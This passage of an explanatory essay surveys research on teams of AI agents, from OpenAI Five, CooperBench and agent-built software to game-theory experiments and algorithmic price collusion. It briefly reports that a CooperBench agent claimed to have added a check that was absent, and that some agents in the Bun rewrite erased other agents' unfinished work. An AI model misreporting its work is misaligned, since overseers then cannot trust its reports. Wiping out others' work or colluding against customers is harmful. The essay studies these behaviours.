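In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system built by OpenAI, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a character, and they could not send each other messages. They had learned by playing an enormous number of games against copies of themselves. During training, the developers gradually increased the share of each copy's reward that depended on the whole team's success.

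Agents that learn this way can do badly with unfamiliar partners, as tests with the card game Hanabi have shown. Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they score as a team by playing cards in the right order. They may give only a few hints, and the rules restrict what a hint can contain. Good players therefore rely on conventions, such as treating the hint "this card is red" as also meaning "play it now". Researchers proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in 2019. Agents that had trained together came close to the maximum score, but many did very badly with equally skilled agents from a separate training run, because each group had developed its own conventions. Later training methods that discouraged arbitrary conventions narrowed the gap considerably.

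The early Hanabi agents, a little like Harari's chimpanzees, cooperated well only with partners they knew. Language models learned from human writing, so models from rival companies can understand each other's messages the first time they interact. But developers train them mostly to answer users, and they have had far less practice working as a team than OpenAI Five, which played millions of games.

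### How engineers build a team

To build a team, engineers run several instances of a language model, give each one instructions and tools, and decide which instances can exchange messages. In one common arrangement, a lead agent divides the work among other agents and combines their results. In another, agents with equal roles discuss their proposals for several rounds until they agree. Agents can also work separately while a program collects their answers, or a lead agent can direct workers who also talk among themselves.

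Agents that share files may not need to send each other messages. Each agent can read what the others have finished and leave a note about what it is doing. This is useful because an instance can use only the text currently given to it, up to a limit called its context window. A new instance has no information about the project until it reads the notes.

Teams of AI agents are expensive to run. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually pay by the token. They therefore pay for a message between agents twice, once when one agent writes it and again when another reads it. Messages also leave out information, since an agent that has read fifty pages can't fit everything it learned into one paragraph.

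### One question, followed through a team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of AI agents, led by one of them, that answers users' research questions. In one test, the engineers asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found them, but a single agent, which searched slowly, one step at a time, failed.

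1. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, since the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise disappear.
2. It divides the question, for instance by giving each of several subagents a group of companies. Each subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and a clear boundary to its task.
3. The subagents search at the same time. Each has its own context window, checks what it finds and adjusts its next search.
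4. They send their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and can create more subagents if something is missing.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished research to their sources, and the user receives the answer.

In this version of the system, the subagents could not coordinate, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked, so their work depended on good instructions at the start. When the lead agent told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both studied 2025 supply chains. Early versions also created 50 subagents for simple questions. The engineers responded by instructing the lead agent to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten only for complex research.

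A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. But the comparison did not hold the number of tokens equal. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

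Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it among agents. A team can still be useful, because a single agent eventually fills its context window, and dividing the reading among several agents is one way around that limit. To find out what the division of labour itself adds, researchers have to compare a team and a single agent with the same budget.

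### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a team with a lead agent, a team of equals, and a hybrid with both a lead agent and discussion among the workers. All five arrangements had the same tools and the same total step limit, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test.

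The table shows a single agent's average score on each test and how much that score changed with the best and worst kinds of team. The changes are relative, so +80.8% in the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
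| Tasks typed as computer commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the tests and kinds of team, which is practically nothing, but there was a large gain on one test and a large loss on another. Some of the smaller differences mean little. On the computer-command test, for example, each of eight models attempted only 20 tasks, so the best team's gain amounts to about one extra success in 160 attempts.

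Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely independent. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third its operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one after another, and it ran out of steps before getting far on any of them.

Minecraft tasks are different because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite in a grid and crafted the wall. A team with a lead agent split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single instant step. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and by then the team had spent much of its budget on messages.

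The financial result refutes the strongest version of the claim attributed to Harari, that AI agents can't work as a team at all. But even with the limit on steps, the researchers estimate that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, with independent agents using the fewest and hybrids the most. This makes the teams' gain in finance somewhat less impressive and their losses elsewhere more striking, since they did worse despite using more tokens.

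Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. They reason that a team has less room to improve on a strong agent but still has to coordinate. The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. In the table, the best team did better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above that threshold, and rose to 79% with a lead agent. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more than how good the single agent is.

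A lead agent can also catch mistakes before they spread. In the same study, coordination failures multiplied by 17.2 among independent agents and by 4.4 in teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate extra work inside the process, but the teams' final failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, their measure of spreading errors no longer had a statistically significant effect on success.

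These results help explain why some earlier research was more favorable to large teams. Many of its tests required only a single answer, so agents did not have to act and then respond to the result. Several agents can vote on such an answer, and independent mistakes tend to cancel out. In a longer task, one agent's mistake changes the situation the others face, and the agents' understandings of that situation increasingly differ.

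Kim and colleagues built a formula that uses the number of tools, the model's ability and other measurements to predict which of the five arrangements will work best. It picked the best one for 87% of the combinations they had set aside to test it, compared with 20% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining about 37% of the variation. They report that the arrangements ranked similarly for newer models they had not used to build the formula, so the pattern is probably not limited to the models of 2025.

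### Why teams fail

The best-known catalogue of failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They examined seven popular systems for building teams of agents, using more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: poor design of the team, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Better designs raised the success rates somewhat. Most of the models were from the GPT-4 generation, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the same kinds of failure appear in later work.

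*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures in teams of AI agents that made forecasts. In one, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a third, agents trying to reach consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases and don't show how common such failures are, but they do show that a group can lose a correct objection even when no member has anything to gain by suppressing it, which is a concern if people rely on AI systems to check one another.

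*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied coordination with as little human help as possible by giving pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same software. In one example, one agent made images modifiable while the other added backups to the same part of the program. The researchers had confirmed that every pair of features could work together, but the obvious ways of writing them often clashed.

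The agents could message each other at any time and take up to 100 actions each, but neither could see the other's copy of the software. At the end, a program merged their changes and tested both features. Agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. When one agent wrote both features alone, it succeeded about twice as often. The difference was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Agents could spare the effort to coordinate on the easiest tasks, and even a single agent usually failed on the hardest ones.

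The agents used as much as 20% of their steps to send messages, yet they succeeded no more often than pairs that could not communicate. The messages did reduce direct clashes between their changes, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn clashed in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But in one case, two agents divided the lines successfully and still failed because they had never discussed which values their code should use.

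Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. The researchers suspect that training is part of the problem, since developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify. That distrust is sensible with an unknown user, but here each agent had to rely on a partner whose work it could not see.

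These percentages come from people who read a small sample of failures. The researchers used GPT-5 to label the visible symptoms in the larger set. Such labels need some caution because *MAESTRO (2026)*, a set of tests for agent teams, found that different AI judges can disagree about exactly why a team failed, even with the same output and definitions.

Adding more agents lowered the success rate in CooperBench. On a subset of 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent had the same independent chance of doing its part, the two-agent result would imply a chance of about 83%, and three agents would succeed about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual rates were well below this, which suggests that the agents increasingly interfered with each other,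 although 46 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) later tested teams of AI agents that build web applications, and found more favourable results at some team sizes. The number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose because coordination took up more of the work. Total token use kept rising beyond that size, and the team that uses the fewest tokens per agent need not produce the best application. These agents worked within an organised process, while the CooperBench agents had to organise themselves.

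### Two large software projects

In 2026, some teams of AI agents completed projects that would have taken human programmers months. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 working sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

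This team had no lead agent, and its members coordinated through shared files rather than messages. To claim a task, an agent created a small file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that stored the project forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the others' changes and deleted the file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

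The system worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working well on Linux, which was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs, so they achieved little more than one agent would have.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the task so that they could divide it. He wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault lay outside the files given to the agents' compiler, and if it failed, an agent could narrow the search further. Different agents could now look for different faults in different files, although they had not become any better at cooperating.

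The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections, but it had serious limits. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Earlier versions of Opus had done worse on the same task, so some of the progress came from better individual models.

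An even larger project was the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript software, from one programming language to another. Bun was written mainly in Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, explains that he wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory-handling mistakes. He estimated that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig would take a small team of engineers a full year. With an early version of Claude Fable 5, he ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, each an automated loop in which agents carried out one kind of task.

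At first the agents shared one copy of the project, and within about two minutes some were using commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Giving every agent a separate copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid those commands, and then split the job among four copies of the project, with 16 agents working on each.

One agent translated each file, two others looked for reasons why the translation was wrong, and another corrected it. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, so they could not simply follow its argument. In one case, a reviewer found that the new code released memory while another part of the program still needed it, although the code looked plausible and the compiler had accepted it. The reviewers were instances of the same model as the translator, which suggests that a fresh instance with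 a different assignment can catch some errors even when the model is the same. It might not catch errors that all instances share.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced the first complete translation of Bun into Rust in about two days. None of it worked, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took them roughly another 12 hours. Later workflows dealt with Bun's existing tests, which contained about a million checks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

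Both accounts come from people who work for the company that sells the model, though the compiler's code is public and Willison checked Bun independently. The projects show that teams of agents can finish very large jobs quickly. Neither tested one agent working alone with the same total budget, so they don't show how much worse or slower it would have been.

### How much of the coordination people designed

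People did a great deal of the organising in all of these successful teams, as the table shows.

| Team | What people arranged | What they left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | the roles, the rules for delegating and the number of agents for each kind of question | the plan for a particular question and its division into parts |
| Carlini's compiler | the goal, the shared files, the system for claiming tasks, the tests and some specialist roles | which task to do next and how to merge changes that clashed |
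| Sumner's translation of Bun | the method, the review process and the order of the work | the translation, the reviews and most of the repairs |

Carlini writes that he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code, and he tried the process on three files before using it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude change the workflow when something went wrong. Both had an unusually clear way to measure success. Carlini could use existing compiler test suites, and Sumner had a working program for the agents to imitate.

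In a review of Carlini's compiler that Willison summarised, the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed but thought that automating the writing of code makes good design more important. Good design also seems to matter for teams of agents. Two agents did worse than one in CooperBench, where nobody divided the work or gave them a shared view of it. The agents in the compiler project had no leader, but they made steady progress because they shared a record of who was doing what and had tests that showed whether a change had worked.

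The line between the two columns isn't fixed, however. Anthropic's lead agent already writes the instructions for its subagents, and Claude edited the workflows that directed other instances of Claude when Sumner asked it to. Even in CooperBench, some pairs of agents coordinated well without any prompting. They confirmed who would do which part, reserved exact ranges of lines of code, or offered their partner a choice between two complete plans. Khatua and colleagues rarely saw such behaviour, and mostly in successful attempts, but they expect that training agents together could make it more reliable.

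## Do AI agents cooperate when their interests conflict?

The agents that wrote the compiler and translated Bun shared a goal, so none of them could gain by letting the others down. But an agent buying for one company can gain at the expense of an agent selling for another. Experiments since 2023 show that language models often cooperate in such situations, though how often varies greatly with the model and with what happens to agents that cheat.

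### When honesty pays

Ann and Ben, the traders with the closed bags, had no reason to be honest because they would meet only once. Suppose instead that after each swap they trade again with probability δ. Ben follows a strategy called grim trigger. He fills his bag until Ann cheats, and after that he always brings an empty one.

If Ann is always honest, she gets 3 points per swap. The expected number of swaps is 1/(1 − δ), so her expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If she cheats at once, she gets 5 points for the first swap and 1 for each later one, which makes 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

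3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Ann gains nothing by waiting before she cheats, because the same comparison applies at every swap.

| Chance of another swap | Ann's expected points if always honest | Ann's expected points if she cheats at once |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 12 | 8 |
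| 90% | 30 | 14 |

Ben could use a milder strategy called tit for tat, starting honestly and then copying Ann's previous move. Ann could then cheat once, accept an empty bag at the next swap while filling her own, and return to honest swaps. She would gain 2 points now and lose 3 at the next swap if there is one, so she comes out ahead by cheating unless δ is at least two thirds. Milder retaliation works only if the partners expect to keep trading for longer, but it lets them recover from a mistake.

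The outcome changes if Ann and Ben know they will trade exactly ten times. Nobody can punish cheating at the tenth swap, so both cheat then. Since both will cheat at the tenth swap anyway, cheating at the ninth has no further consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier swap, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Traders may fail to cooperate even if they expect to keep trading for a long time. If both always bring empty bags, neither can gain by being honest alone, so permanent cheating is also stable.

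### Reputation, punishment and talk

Repetition does not help strangers who will never meet again, and Harari's theory is mainly about strangers. Reputation can take its place. If Ann's next partner can see that she cheated Ben, he can bring an empty bag, so Ann loses later trades with other people. But the record also has to show why Ann brought an empty bag. She could have been cheating or punishing a cheat, and partners who can't tell the difference will punish people for punishing cheats.

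In a larger group, withholding help from a cheat also hurts the honest members. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In one version, four players each receive 20 points and choose how many to put into a pool. Every point in the pool gives 0.4 points to each player, including those who contributed nothing. If everyone contributes all their points, each ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute all of theirs, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24.

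One remedy is to let players pay to take points away from particular members of the group. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) recounts experiments with people which found that this sustains cooperation and that people choose to move to groups with such penalties. But the punisher has to pay, so each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

Talk can also help, because it lets players agree on what a fair share is and object when somebody takes more.

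### The first experiments with language models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each other and simple programs in games with a fixed number of rounds (*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). GPT-4 did well for itself in the prisoner's dilemma, but after a single defection by its partner, it always defected for the rest of the game.

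GPT-4 did worse in a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. A simple solution is to take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but did not act on the prediction. Akata and colleagues therefore tried having the model state its prediction before each choice.

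By contrast, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that other early models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were more forgiving in the repeated dilemma than people usually are.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same model, share a renewable resource such as the fish in a lake. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's fishing doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each month indefinitely, but if they each take 20, no fish are left. Only the most powerful models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs.

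Communication was essential to the successes. The failures may also have been partly due to agents not foreseeing the long-term effects of their choices. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives this possibility as the reason the researchers told agents, in one version of the instructions, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount.

More recent agents can still ruin a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents represented households with spare electricity by day and a shortage at night. Their instructions were to keep their own supply going and did not mention preserving the reserve they shared. They overused it and ended up worse off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may overlook sustainability unless told to consider it, and that an agent told to hold back will lose out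 to agents that aren't.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game to test whether agents could develop generosity over several generations. Each agent began with 10 units. In every round, one member of a random pair chose how much to give up, and the other received double that amount. Donors could see information about the recipient's reputation. The higher-scoring half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents received strategies from earlier agents.

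Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more resources than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ended up with more than societies of GPT-4o. Each society contained only one model, so the experiment did not show how the three would treat one another.

### Tournaments with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's trade. Most had 24 players, with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten conventional programs, including tit for tat and grim trigger. Every player met every other in each of five phases. High-scoring strategies then gained copies at the expense of low-scoring ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that a match would end after each round and instructed them to maximise their total score.

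The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the last row, the chance of another round is 25%, below the threshold of 50%, and Gemini switched to defection, as the theory recommends. The number of Gemini players grew from 2 of 24 to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had no players left by the third phase.

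Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played in another tournament with two conventional programs. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. They differed most after a partner exploited them. Claude cooperated again in the next round 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%.

The tournaments produced nearly 32,000 decisions by language models, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance events in an early phase could have affected every later phase. Still, Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also found that models are capable players. The models matched the best of 240 conventional strategies and responded within a few rounds when a partner changed its strategy.

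### Reasoning and free-riding

Companies now train many models to reason in writing before they answer, and several studies have linked this reasoning to selfish play. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play one round of a public goods game in groups of four. The game doubled the group's contributions and split them equally, so each point contributed returned only half a point to its giver. Across 100 trials per condition, cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers had the model reason step by step, and also fell when the model reconsidered its decision.

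*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about models trained to reason. They tended to let others pay for the public good.

Reasoning may not fully explain why models defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, each played for a single round. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. So did a version of Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about 20% of public goods games. The researchers suspect that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

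All six models had instructions to maximise their own points. Defecting is the correct way to do that in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so these results are little evidence of how the models would act if their users also cared about the other side. They do show that the models usually play selfishly when a user asks them to.

### What gets rival models to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games to see what would make cooperation worthwhile for the same self-interested agents. They tried repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and chose among them by vote.

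A mediator is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it, under a rule that everyone can read. In Ann and Ben's trade, it could fill both bags if both traders delegate, and leave the delegating trader's bag empty if only one does. Delegating never gives Ann fewer points than cheating, and it gives her more if Ben delegates too. A mediator resembles the programs that read each other's code, except that the traders only need to understand the mediator's rule.

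A contract moves points between the players. Suppose that anyone who cheats an honest partner must give that partner 3 points. A player then gets 3 points for honesty whatever the partner does, compared with 2 for cheating an honest partner and 1 for cheating back. The transfer compensates the victim, unlike a fine that goes to a court.

The researchers tested every pairing of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0% means the players did no better than if all had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if all had cooperated.

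| Arrangement | Gain from cooperation, all models equally common | Gain after the best-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the record of partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 99.9% |

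The last column shows the calculated effect of users gradually moving to models that scored better. This shift nearly eliminated the little cooperation there was without a supporting arrangement, but made cooperation almost universal with repetition, a mediator or a contract. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as the way to get more points for themselves. Agents therefore don't have to care about each other to cooperate, so people can't count on selfishness to keep AI systems from joining forces.

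Reputation worked worst, although it is the arrangement most like trade between strangers. Repetition and reputation both had an 80% chance of another round, well above the threshold, and the researchers prove that both can support full cooperation. But the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Extra information about earlier partners should help to distinguish punishers from cheats, but it made results worse. By contrast, in an experiment with people that Tewolde and colleagues cite, participants gave more when they had to rely on reputation than when they dealt repeatedly with the same partner.

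The experimenters' software also helped the successful arrangements by carrying out every mediator's rule and enforcing every contract, so the agents never had to maintain a court or find a mediator they could trust.

Language-model agents that predate the models in CoopEval had similar trouble with unfamiliar partners in a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference. Entrants designed agents for simulated social situations, from negotiations to problems that required collective action. The agents had to find opportunities for mutual gain with partners and in circumstances they had not met before. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported large gaps in these skills, especially in situations that called for persuasion or for enforcing a norm.

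### How much models differ

The broadest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The models were much more alike in pure coordination games, where each player benefits from matching the other.

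Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Installing a new version can therefore greatly change how much an agent cooperates, and greater ability doesn't predict whether cooperation will rise or fall.

Many of the games had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, while people usually do so in only 10 to 20%.

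Cooperating in the last round is the closest these games come to loyalty without expectation of repayment, which might be what Harari thinks machines lack. Affonso interprets Claude's behaviour as a sign that it values cooperation in itself, but allows that the model may not apply backward induction here. The figure also averages over very different opponents, including some that always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so it probably cooperated in the last round more often with partners who had cooperated earlier.

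The 48-fold difference between the extremes also needs some caution, because the two models were tested differently. GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models, most of them small, played each other, themselves and fixed programs, five times in each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only the programs, once each. The large models are easier to compare with one another, and the gap between them is much smaller. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The number of trials is also uncertain, because Affonso gives 51,906 for the whole study but 54,560 for the 16-model part alone.

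*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It found a tendency towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, consistent with the middle figures above. The models that defect in a single round can cooperate when the game is repeated, much as the theory predicts.

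### When agents can punish

Punishment helps groups of people, but it can backfire among language models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 9,115 trials with 12 models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. One of the games was the four-player public goods game described above. In some versions, agents could also give up 1 point to remove 3 points from another agent.

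Of the nine models with enough data, four contributed less by the final round when punishment was available. The largest drop was 53% of the points each agent had received. Models that spent the most on punishment generally reduced their contributions the most, and the two that never punished anyone kept contributing the same amount.

This may be partly because agents punished the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that agents often punished those who had contributed more, but the model with 32 billion weights punished those who had contributed less. Larger models might therefore use penalties better, but neither study tested the most capable ones.

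### Do the games measure cooperation?

The models' familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma may explain some of these results. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes the same objection to research on conventions among AI agents.

Researchers often remove a game's name so that models won't recognise it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, left out the prison story and labelled the choices blue and yellow. This precaution has limits. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models frequently recognised disguised versions of simple games, such as noughts and crosses, from the rules alone.

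Changing the payoffs is a better test, because it makes the memorised answer wrong. Bin Tareaf made cooperation the better choice in every round of the dilemma, whatever the other player did. One model, Qwen3-32B, cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were still playing the usual game. Three of ten models sometimes defected in the last round in this way.

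He also tested a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing normally leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, refusing gave the responder 40 points, so a sensible responder would refuse any offer below that. Only one of the 12 models switched from refusing to accepting at the right threshold, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Another accepted as little as 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing.

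These were small models, and some newer models do respond to incentives. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end, partly to make memorised strategies less useful. As that chance rose, Gemini's cooperation fell from 85.2% to 2.2%, which is hard to explain if it was just repeating a favourite strategy.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as incentives. In Bin Tareaf's study, reversing the order of the two choices lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. Changes of this kind had significant effects in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes in content, such as describing the agent as self-interested, did in 56 of 111.

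*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also found that cooperation differed significantly when researchers described the same dilemma differently. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 30 runs per condition. Affonso shuffled the labels and order of the choices, which guards against one source of error, but did not test different cover stories or goals on a large scale.

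The stakes are also imaginary, so a model's motive to collect points comes only from its instructions and training. The games are therefore a poor guide to what models want, if they want anything. They are more useful for predicting what an agent will do when a company instructs it to maximise profit, because that instruction resembles the one in the game. But agents doing real work can also lie about the quality of goods, renegotiate a deal or ask their owners for advice, none of which is possible in a game where the only move is to choose between two letters.

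Models may also play differently against copies of themselves, as the experiments on similarity suggested. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested this in repeated public goods games, telling some models that they were playing against themselves and others that their opponent was "another AI agent". In its two-player studies, contributions changed in five or six of the nine combinations of instructions. Models instructed to favour the group generally gave less when told they faced themselves, while those instructed to be selfish gave more. In a later study with four instances of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more under every set of instructions when told the others were copies.

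GovSim and the donor game are weak evidence about agents from rival companies, since the agents in each group all ran on the same model. CoopEval's pairings of different models are more informative. In those pairings, agents often cooperated when a mediator or contract protected them from exploitation.

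## Do pricing and trading systems collude?

Cooperation between competing sellers usually harms their customers, and many sellers already let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. The owners of this software want as much profit as possible, which is a reason for it to cooperate with competitors.

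### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose the only two petrol stations in a town each earn €100 a day when they compete and €150 when both charge a high price. A station that undercuts a high-priced neighbour earns €200 a day until the neighbour reacts. If the neighbour cuts its price the next day and both then compete for three days, the first station earns €500 over the four days, compared with €600 if it had kept its price high. But if the neighbour takes five days to react and three days of competition follow, undercutting earns €1,300 over the eight days, compared with €1,200 for keeping the price high.

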